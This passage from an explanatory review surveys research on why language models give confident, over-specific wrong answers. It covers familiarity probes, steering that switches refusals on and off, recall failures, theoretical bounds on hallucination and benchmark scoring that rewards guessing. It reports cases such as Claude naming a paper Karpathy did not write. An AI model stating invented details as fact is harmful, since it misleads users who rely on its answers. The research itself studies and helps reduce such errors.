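| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high reasoning | 3.1% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

The models could compare two profiles almost perfectly when given both, but often failed when they had to recall the same information. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, but GPT-5.2 only slightly. Gemini's low error rates may be partly due to its role in writing the questions.

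Missing knowledge still mattered. With low reasoning, Claude was wrong on 19.0% of the questions where it got both facts right and on 39.7% of those where it did not. In every setting, Claude and the other models got both facts wrong in no more than 5.5% of their errors.

The last column probably overstates how often the models knew both facts, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. In Claude's 699 errors at low reasoning, it got both facts right in 424 cases, one right in 266 and neither in 9. If it guessed whenever it didn't know a fact, with an even chance of being right, it would have known both facts in only about 167 of the errors, or 24%, compared with the 61% in the table. Real guesses don't have exactly even odds, so this estimate is rough, but even the lower figure leaves many errors that missing knowledge does not explain.

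### Familiarity is more than fame

Hu and colleagues explain these errors in much the same way as the overshadowing papers, by how often associations occur in the training text. In simplified form, their theorem is

P(familiar answer) / P(right answer) ≳ F × C

F is how many times more often the familiar association occurs in training than the one the question calls for. C compares how strongly each association leads to its answer, and the derivation assumes it is at least 1. The model therefore favours the familiar answer whenever its association is more frequent. But the derivation also assumes that the question does not shift the model from one association to the other. These assumptions make frequency decide the answer, so the theorem does not show that real models work this way.

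In all eight settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, as measured by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that models choose the more famous scientist. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. Models may make fewer errors in these cases because they know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 erred more often when it missed the fact that excluded the wrong scientist (46.0%) than when it missed the fact about the right one (31.8%).

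Hu and colleagues conclude that the harmful associations link a person to a particular attribute, such as a prize or a university. They could not count these associations, because the training texts of all four models are secret.

The questions in the second part of TrapQA contain the decisive information, so errors on them cannot be due to missing facts about a person. In one of the 500 questions, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the model has to choose between towing the trailer there and walking over without it. An evaluated model chose to walk. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model.

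### Wrong associations that survive repeated sampling

Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model asked where he was born may answer "Chicago" instead of the correct "Honolulu". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of error. Associated errors depend on something the model has learned about the person, while unassociated errors hardly depend on the person, as when a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

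The researchers gave 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates to two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the output distribution changed. If it changed by more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. By this rule, 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 errors (16%) were associated. This share depends a good deal on the cut-off, and some correct answers would also fall below it.

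Associated errors were more common for well-known people. For the people with the most Wikipedia views, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were associated. For the people with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%.

Cheang and colleagues tested consistency by sampling five answers to each of 200 prompts per category at temperature 0.7. For Llama, agreement among the samples distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84, but the figure for associated errors was only 0.62. Mistral's results were almost the same. Repeated sampling can therefore detect some associated errors, but it misses many. The probability of the answer was no better than chance at distinguishing Llama's associated errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.49.

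TrapQA's scientist questions gave a similar result. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated wrong choices from right ones with an AUROC of 0.53. That alone does not prove the errors were consistent, since the score would also be near 0.5 if right and wrong answers varied equally. Familiar associations could explain some of the self-consistent errors Tan and colleagues found, but no one has tested this on the same answers.

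### How common such errors are in ordinary use

The high error rates in these experiments are weak evidence of how often models get ordinary questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose the imbalance and trained models on invented facts. In natural text, a fact appears in so many wordings that nobody can measure its popularity precisely, so the law cannot yet predict the error rate for a real question. TrapQA pairs unusually similar scientists and uses descriptions designed to fit both. Hu and colleagues say it does not measure how common such errors are outside the test.

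Cheang and colleagues found that the share of associated errors was 16% for Llama and 14% for Mistral. These figures are closer to natural rates because the prompts concern real people, but they come from two small base models and four kinds of fact. Their method can show that an answer depends on the person's name, but not which training text produced the link.

The experiments compare one specific answer with another, such as New York City with Barcelona, so none of them tests whether models prefer specific answers to general ones. TrapQA counts anything except the two names as wrong. Cheang and colleagues left out places because a city, a state and a country could all be correct. They kept birth dates, so some answers they counted as wrong may contain the right year, but they don't report how many. A familiar association can also favour a general word, as it did with "professional" in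 the occupation prompts. These studies therefore help explain why a model gives a particular wrong detail, but not why it gives a detail at all.

### When the broader answer is wrong too

A strong association can supply a name, place or date, so the model's answer can be precise, consistent and wrong. The right answer still had a probability of at least 0.2 against the wrong alternatives at the first token, but a strong association may leave it with far less.

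Suppose a model trained on the invented events gives "New York City" a probability of 0.9 for the Barcelona event. At least 16 of 20 samples will then agree on New York City about 96% of the time. Under Ellinger and Groh's rule, that agreement would appear to justify naming the city. A more cautious method might fall back to "the United States" or "North America", but both are wrong because the correct city is in Spain. The model's uncertainty does not reveal the error, since almost all of its probability is on one city.

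In other cases, a true broader answer exists but is more than one level up. If a model's answer for Obama's birthplace is "Chicago", broadening it to the state gives "Illinois", which is also wrong. It has to be broadened again, to "the United States", to be correct. If every sampled answer is "Chicago", the samples don't show that the answer needs to be that broad.

For questions about who someone is, a broader answer may be true but useless. If a model chooses Einstein when the answer is Witten, "a theoretical physicist" would be correct, but the question already includes that. Gemini wrote the description in the question to fit both men, so it contains much of what they have in common.

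Such errors are easier to detect with information from outside the model. When a separate checking program had the full profiles of both scientists, it distinguished Llama's wrong choices from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.99. When no such source is available, Hu and colleagues suggest asking the model about the relevant facts separately and reconsidering the original answer if it conflicts with the replies. They have not tested this method, and it would fail whenever the same false association determined those replies.

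## What a model represents before it gives a detail

Repeated sampling uses only a model's outputs, so it misses errors that the model makes every time, though signs of these errors could still exist inside the model. Before producing a token, a model passes the text through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token so far. The last layer's activations determine the output distribution. With an open model, researchers can read the activations and look for signs that the person in the question is unfamiliar to the model or that a specific answer is coming.

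Srinivas and colleagues looked for evidence that language models can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones and can control how specific their answers are. A model that could do both would have what it needs for a Gricean retreat, which means giving a less specific answer when it doesn't know the detail. The researchers conclude that models have information about both familiarity and specificity but don't combine it.

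### Real names and invented names

The sentences came from T-REx, a collection that matches facts in Wikidata with text from Wikipedia. Srinivas and colleagues chose eight kinds of fact that each have a single right answer:

- where a person was born or died
- where a company was founded or has its headquarters
- which network first aired a programme, and who owns a product
- which genre a musician plays, and which position an athlete plays

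For each fact, Gemma 4 31B wrote prompts of three lengths, from "Allan Peiper was born in" to a version with a sentence or two of background. It removed words that gave the answer away, such as "Australian". It also wrote ten generic completions, such as "his hometown" and "a region in his country", and made up names to replace the real one. The names that replaced Peiper's sounded Australian.

The study used the Pythia family of base models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They were trained only on The Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could count how often a name occurred in training. The researchers did this for a sample of 1,000 names for each kind of fact. Depending on the kind of fact, the median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names and between 0 and 2 for invented names. A "known" name in this study is therefore one that occurs in the training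 text, whether or not the model can answer questions about it.

The first probe read the activations at the last token of the name and predicted whether the name was real or invented. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, its AUROC was above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It worked best on layers just before the middle of the model.

This is good evidence that activations differ between names that are common in a model's training data and names that are not, but weaker evidence that they represent whether the model can answer. A name might occur 500 times in race results without the person's birthplace ever appearing beside it. The probe also worked, though less well, on the smallest models, which can store few facts about individual people, so it may be detecting familiar sequences of tokens. Gemma also generated all the invented names, and any patterns in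 its choices would help the probe. A stricter test would use only real names that are equally common in The Pile, and check whether the probe predicts which birthplaces the model gets right.

### Predicting a specific completion

The second probe used the activations at the token just before the completion to predict whether the completion would be specific or generic. Its labelled examples came from another model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, which judged how specific each completion was and whether it followed from the true answer. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.4% of specificity labels and 94.1% of truth labels. To limit the cost, the researchers did this for only two models, Pythia 1.4B and 12B.

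The probe did no better than chance on early layers. Its AUROC rose strongly in later layers and was higher for the 12B model. Srinivas and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents in advance how specific its answer will be.

A simpler explanation is that the late layers already encode the answer's first token. Activations at this position determine the next token's probability, so a probe on the last layers should be able to tell "Melbourne" from the "a" of "a small town" almost by definition. This would also explain why the probe predicted greedy completions better than sampled ones, since sampling adds a random draw whose result the activations cannot contain. A probe that succeeded several tokens earlier would be better evidence of anticipation.

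### Specific answers about people who don't exist

The two models mostly gave specific answers when left to complete the sentences, whether the name was real or invented. These answers were often right for real names, but no specific place can be right for an invented one.

A model might do this only because it starts on a specific answer and then has to finish it. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues measured how strongly the models expected completions that the researchers supplied. They used surprisal:

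surprisal = −log₂ P(completion)

A completion with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The smaller Pythia models assigned lower surprisal to true generic completions than to false specific ones. The larger models assigned lower surprisal to the false specific ones, and they favoured specific completions more strongly when the prompt contained more background.

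Style could account for much of this. "Allan Peiper was born in his hometown" is an odd sentence that people rarely write, because it tells the reader nothing. Any model that predicts text well should give it a low probability, whatever information it has about Peiper. Larger models predict text better, so style could also explain why the preference for specific answers grows with size. Comparing the same words after different names would remove the effect of style:

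shift = surprisal("his hometown" after a real name) − surprisal("his hometown" after an invented name)

A positive shift would mean that the generic answer becomes more likely when the name is unfamiliar, even if a specific answer is still the most likely. Srinivas and colleagues instead base their conclusion on comparing specific with generic completions.

Most of the generic completions are also trivial in Yona, Aharoni and Geva's sense, since "his hometown" fits everyone. It would be more useful for a model to answer "Australia" instead of "Victoria". The study accepts "Australia" as a true answer for the real Allan Peiper, but an invented cyclist has no country of birth. The tests on invented names can therefore show whether a model replaces a guess with an empty phrase, but not whether it names a country instead of a state when it has information about the country.

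The models tested were all base models, with no instruction tuning. In the text they learned from, a place name usually follows "was born in". An assistant can also decline to answer, so an unfamiliar name can affect whether it answers as well as what it says.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Earlier work on assistants had found a signal for familiar names and tested whether models use it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They classed basketball players, films, cities and songs as known or unknown based on the model's own answers about them. For example, a film was known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers dropped the cases in between.

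They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as the sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. These patterns are called directions, and each can be active or inactive on a given token. For every direction, the researchers calculated

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

They also did the reverse calculation to find directions that mark unknown names, then kept the directions that worked best across all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". One extra letter made Jordan's name count as unknown, so these directions also respond to how familiar the written name is.

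To test whether the model uses the signal, Ferrando and colleagues changed it:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Researchers gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B a set of 100 questions about unknown names. The model refused nearly all of them when the researchers added the direction for unknown names, and far fewer when they removed that direction from its weights. Adding the direction for known names made the model answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist.

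The researchers had found these directions in the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so instruction tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. The signal also affects how the model recalls facts. Later parts of the model copy information from the name to the place where the answer begins, and they drew less on the name when the researchers added the direction for unknown names.

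These changes were large, with α set so that the added pattern was about twice the size of the activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment shows that the signal can control refusals, but not how much it contributes to them in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model several generations old by now. It works in three steps:

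1. A question activates a circuit that leads the model to state that it has too little information. This circuit is on by default.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known names and known answers. These suppress the default.
3. With the default off, the model gives its answer, "basketball".

An unknown name, such as Michael Batkin, doesn't suppress Claude's default of declining to answer, so Claude doesn't name his sport. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

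The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the name can still switch off the default, and the model then produces a plausible answer. The company's researchers saw this when they asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on deep learning that he did not write. "He has published on deep learning" would have been true, though less specific.

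This could help explain over-specific answers about people a model has only partial information about. A question about the date of David Lean's death contains a familiar name, which would switch off the default. The circuit as described controls only whether the model answers, not how detailed the answer is, so a model with good grounds for only the month would give a day as well. Neither group traced a question of this kind, so the explanation is untested.

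Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Some follow-up tests gave unexpected results. For example, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude refuse to answer a question about Michael Jordan.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty when the chat model did answer, using its activations after the question and before the first word of the answer. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, one direction in these activations separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same direction was most active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. The model therefore gave some wrong answers despite an internal sign of uncertainty. But with an AUROC of 0.73, a model that refused whenever this sign appeared would also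 withhold many correct answers.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model can give the right answer and by how certain it is of the wrong one.

| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can give the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
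| Cannot give the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers tested what a model could answer by giving it three worked examples followed by a question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions. For each question, they took one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six matched the answer key, and as not knowing it if none did. They left out the few questions with a mix of right and wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B got all six right on 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions and none right on 30.6%.

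They then repeated the questions each model could answer, with a different introduction and one worked example. Some introductions asked for accurate answers, some imitated ordinary users, and others lowered the stakes or contained typing errors. Between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, dataset and introduction. For example, Gemma 2 9B had correctly answered "pentahedron" when asked for a solid with five flat faces, but answered "pentagon" after an instruction to be "fully correct and factual".

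Part of this error rate may come from giving one worked example instead of three. The test also shows only that the model could give the right answer under one prompt, not that it knew the answer under all of them. Even so, a harmless change of wording was enough to make the model miss a question it had answered correctly six times out of six.

Simhi and colleagues tested their categories by subtracting the average activations for errors from the average for correct answers and adding the result to the model's activations. This cannot give a model new facts, so it should help only where the model already knows the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of other errors. The difference supports the categories, though around four in five errors made despite knowledge remained.

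The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. The cut-off for each was the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones. The models were certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite having the knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes the same kind of error and reports that instruction tuning makes certainty a poorer guide to whether an answer is wrong.

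The 43% is a share of the errors only. Multiplying the highest figures for both steps (0.139 × 0.43) gives about 6% of the questions a model could answer, and multiplying the lowest gives about 0.3%. Errors made with certainty on questions a model could answer were therefore uncommon in these tests.

First-token probability can also exaggerate certainty when two answers start the same way, as "pentahedron" and "pentagon" do. For the base version of Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, 39.6% of the errors made despite knowledge counted as certain by first-token probability, but only 20.0% did by semantic entropy. For the instruction-tuned version, the share was slightly higher by semantic entropy (31.2%) than by first-token probability (28.7%), so shared openings can't explain these certain errors in general.

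Errors made with certainty also tended to recur. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, such errors under two different introductions overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. These confident errors were less consistent across models. On questions that two models could both answer, the models shared only 9% to 16% of the errors that either made.

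A probe could detect errors that a model made despite knowing the correct answer, and it lost less than five percentage points of accuracy when the researchers trained it on one kind of introduction and tested it on another. But the probe read the activations at the last token of the answer, so the result doesn't show that the errors could be detected before the model produced them.

These errors differ from over-specific ones because a model that can reliably answer "pentahedron" has grounds for that level of detail, and a broader answer would only lose information. The answer key also has only one level of detail, so a model that always gets the year right but never the day would count as not knowing the date.

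### Facts that are stored but not recalled

The models in *HACK* were small, with at most 27 billion parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and separated facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall when asked.

They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each model gave eight responses to every question at temperature 1, and another model graded them:

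grade = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

A fact counts as stored, or "encoded" in the paper's terms, if the model can complete it when given the Wikipedia text that comes before the answer, typically about 100 words. In one task the model continues the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about it. It needs a grade above 0.5 on at least one of the two. A fact counts as known if the grade is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions. For the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, two questions ask where Oasis first played, in different words, and two ask which band first played there.

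The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered without first writing out intermediate steps. When they did write out steps, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. Model size mattered more for storage than for recall. As Google's Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts it had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, and recall failures made up a growing share of its remaining errors.

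The definitions account for some of this gap, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any single test, whether or not the original text is present, and the results are independent. It would count as storing 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and knowing 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. In practice, results for the same fact are not independent, so this calculation overstates the effect.

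The same arithmetic affects the comparison between popular and obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the problem with obscure facts is mostly recall. But a similar gap could appear without a separate failure of recall. If the chance of passing a single test fell from 96% to 89%, the share of known facts would fall from 85% to 63% while storage stayed near 99%.

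GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. The unequal definitions can't have produced this difference, because both directions had the same number of questions. For most of the models, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones when the answer appeared in a list of options, so the models could recognise right answers that they could not produce.

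Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Part of the difference may also arise because a fact that narrowly fails one of the four questions is easier to recover than one the model always gets wrong.

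Whether an answer is too specific can depend on whether the model thinks before answering. Suppose a model gives varying days for a birth date when it answers directly, but consistently gives the same day when it thinks first. By Ellinger and Groh's rule, the full date would be too specific in the first case and well founded in the second. For facts that a model has stored, better recall would preserve detail that would be lost by giving only the year.

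The study can't show how often models recall part of a fact. The grader separately labelled responses that were right but at a different level of detail, and the researchers left these out of the grade. Together with responses that gave no answer, they made up less than 5% of the total. Broader answers were therefore rare, though the prompts asked for a short reply containing only the answer.

### Information that a model contains but may not use

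A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's activations, can detect a property even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a probe might learn to tell whether a name sounds Russian, even if this has no effect on the date of birth the model gives. Researchers supply the labels and train the probe, so they do part of the work of finding the pattern.

To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues did this for refusals, and their results make it likely that a signal for familiar names affects whether chat models answer. Srinivas and colleagues trained probes but did not change the activations. They found that a probe can identify unfamiliar names, but that the models give specific answers anyway. This is compatible with two explanations. The models may lack a way to turn the signal into a broader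 answer, or the signal may concern only the name and not what the model can state about the person.

The claim that a model "knows but does not act on it" is therefore well supported in a limited sense. Models give wrong answers to questions they answer correctly under another prompt, and they fail to recall facts they can complete in the original text. There is also some evidence that signs of doubt come before wrong answers. None of these studies shows that a model represents that it has grounds for the year but not the day, and then gives the day anyway.

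Testing whether a model has an internal signal that controls the level of detail would require questions on which its samples agree about the year but not the day. Researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that separates these questions from ones where the samples agree on the full date, and then strengthen it gradually. If the answer changed from "April 20, 1991" to "April 1991" before the model refused to answer, the direction would control the level of detail. A change straight from the full date to a refusal would mean that the direction controls only whether the model answers.

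## Why training and grading can reward a specific guess

A model's internal signs of doubt affect its answers only if training has connected them to its output. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary training may instead encourage guesses. Some false statements follow from the statistics of pretraining, when a base model learns to predict text. Post-training (instruction tuning and all later stages) could remove many of them, but the tests developers use to compare models score a guess higher than an admission of doubt.

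One of their examples is the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the co-authors. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the day and month and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

### Producing true statements and recognising them

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats error-free training text. But both are poor at predicting new text, which is what pretraining is meant to teach. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that matches its training text well will make some kinds of errors even if everything in that text is true.

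The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels statements true or false. Half of the statements in the classifier's test are true, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text. The other half are plausible but false, each equally likely to be drawn. The classifier labels a statement true if the language model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements.

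A hypothetical example with 10 true statements and 1,000 false ones shows why the classifier's mistakes reappear in the model's output. The cut-off in this example is 1/1,000.

- Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 50 of the false statements. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/1,000, so it outputs one of them more than 5% of the time.
- Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects true statements that make up 15% of the training text. A calibrated model gives 15% of its probability to rejected statements as a whole. At most 10 of these are true, with a probability of at most 1/1,000 each, so at least 14% goes to false statements.

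The model therefore outputs false statements at least 19% of the time. The classifier is wrong on 5% of the false half of its test and 15% of the true half, or 10% overall. The general result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (number of true statements / number of false statements) − δ

In the example, this is 20% − 1% − 0 = 19%. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

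Generating true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares learning arbitrary facts to learning to label photographs of pets with their birthdays. No algorithm could predict the labels for new photographs, because a picture of a dog doesn't show when the dog was born.

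The most specific details are often the most arbitrary. A person's name may help a model guess which country they come from, but not the day of the month they were born. Models should therefore make this kind of error more often about birth days than about countries.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues give a bound on the error rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. It strengthens an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2024) and has these conditions:

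- Each question has one correct answer, which chance has picked from a set of equally likely answers. The answer to one question gives no information about any other.
- Each answer has only one wording.
- The training text gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", and never a wrong answer.
- Questions come up as often in use as they did in the training text.

Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any method of training a model on N examples gives

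error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training data, and W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays without the year, W is 364.

Counting facts that appear once comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a text concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then roughly 20% of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthday has not appeared. A model that matches the text gives these people birthdays too, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

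The next table applies the theorem to birthdays with s = 20% and δ = 0. The last column uses a second part of the theorem, which shows that some calibrated model has an error rate below a certain level.

| Training examples | Error rate of any model is at least | Some calibrated model achieves at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no useful bound | 33% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

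The theorem therefore gives a tight estimate only for very large numbers of examples.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is looser than the theorem itself, which counts statements rather than people. Suppose a text mentions 200 people's birthdays once each and another 800 people's ten times each. Then 20% of the birthdays appear once, but they make up only 200 of the 8,200 statements, so s is 2.4%. The theorem also weights errors by how often questions come up, and questions about famous people come up most.

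The bound is also weak for less specific answers. Someone's month of birth has only 11 wrong answers, so 2/W is 18% and almost cancels an s of 20%. The theorem allows only a full answer or "I don't know", so it doesn't cover a model that gives the year without the day.

Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared once. Deliberately miscalibrating the model by repeating about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases. Both results fit the theorem, since a larger δ allows a lower error rate.

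### Why guessing pays under ordinary grading

The pretraining argument applies to base models. Developers then train these models further, partly to stop them making things up, so the errors that remain need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to how tests award points.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing it earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a random date on each of 10,000 questions about people's birthdays can expect about 27 points.

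Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for "I don't know", but probably less than for a fair answer with invented details.

In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, the older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would put the newer one ahead, with 20.7 points per 100 questions against 20.25.

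### The birthplace example under different scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues note that such grading also gives no credit to a model that leaves out doubtful details, and they contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". They don't calculate scores for different levels of detail. The table extends their argument by showing the average score for each reply in the invented birthplace example, where Melbourne has a probability of 0.30 and Australia 0.75.

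| Scoring rule | "Melbourne" | "Australia" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for the exact city, 0 for anything else | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| As above, with half a point for naming only the right country | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 point for the exact city, −1 for any other answer | −0.40 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 point for the exact city, half a point for only the right country, −1 for errors | −0.40 | 0.125 | 0 |

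If only the exact city earns credit, "Australia" scores no better than "I don't know", even though it is the answer most likely to be true. If the country earns half credit, "Australia" is the best reply. If wrong answers are penalised and the country earns no credit, the best reply is "I don't know". If wrong answers are penalised and the country earns half credit, "Australia" is the best reply again, and guessing the city scores worse than "I don't know".

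These results depend on the size of the partial credit. Without penalties, "Australia" scores higher on average than "Melbourne" if its credit is more than 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4 points. The rule doesn't always favour broad answers. A model that gives Melbourne a probability of 0.70 and Australia 0.95 should name the city, which would earn 0.70 points on average, compared with 0.475 for the country.

Partial credit can also encourage the specific guess if a grader gives it for wrong cities in the right country. "Melbourne" would then earn half a point when the person was born in Sydney or Brisbane. Its average score would be 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.525, above the 0.375 for "Australia".

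### Stated confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the scoring rule as part of each question. The instruction names a confidence target t and says that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9.

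Test designers have used hidden penalties before. When the target is stated, a single model can be the best at every target because it can adjust its answers. If the target is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a cautious model will do best on some tests and a bold one on others. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state their targets, since a few extra hallucination tests would have little effect when many others reward guessing.

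They call the resulting aim behavioural calibration, in which a model gives the most useful response that it is at least t confident in. This definition can cover how specific an answer should be as well as whether to give one. In the birthplace example, a target of 0.25 allows "Melbourne" and 0.7 allows "Australia". A target of 0.8 still allows "Australia or New Zealand" (probability 0.85), and at 0.9 the model should say that it doesn't know. But the points awarded have to match the stated target. If the target is 0.5 but "Australia" earns only half a point and a mistake costs 1 point, answering "Australia" beats abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 0.67.

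The paper's formal analysis covers only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", a division it calls "a false trichotomy". It lists hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. It notes that stating confidence as a number can sound unnatural, as in a reply that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

So far, models follow stated targets poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later version of the proposal, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t, the stated target. This scoring produces the same decisions as the original. Kalai and colleagues tried this version on four frontier models, which abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

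Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a target of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

The models' poor knowledge of their own confidence cannot fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked them whether to give it or abstain. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly. But these models had not been trained under such a rule, and Kalai and colleagues expect the benefit to come from developers adapting their models to it.

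### Copying writers who knew the detail

Neither the once-seen bound nor the grading argument explains why a guess takes the form of a city or a full date. One possible explanation is that the model imitates the level of detail in its training text. Someone who puts a birth date in an obituary has usually looked it up, and someone who doesn't know the date rarely writes about it. The text therefore contains many exact dates and few admissions of ignorance. A model that learns to reproduce this text learns to give as much detail as the writers did, without having their knowledge.

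Leo Gao's 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, explains the mechanism. Behaviour cloning means training a model to do what human demonstrators did. If the demonstrators knew something that the model does not, then

P(x) = sum over all h of P(x | h) × P(h)

where x is what the demonstrator writes and h is the missing information. Sampling from P(x) is the same as guessing h and then writing as if the guess were known to be true.

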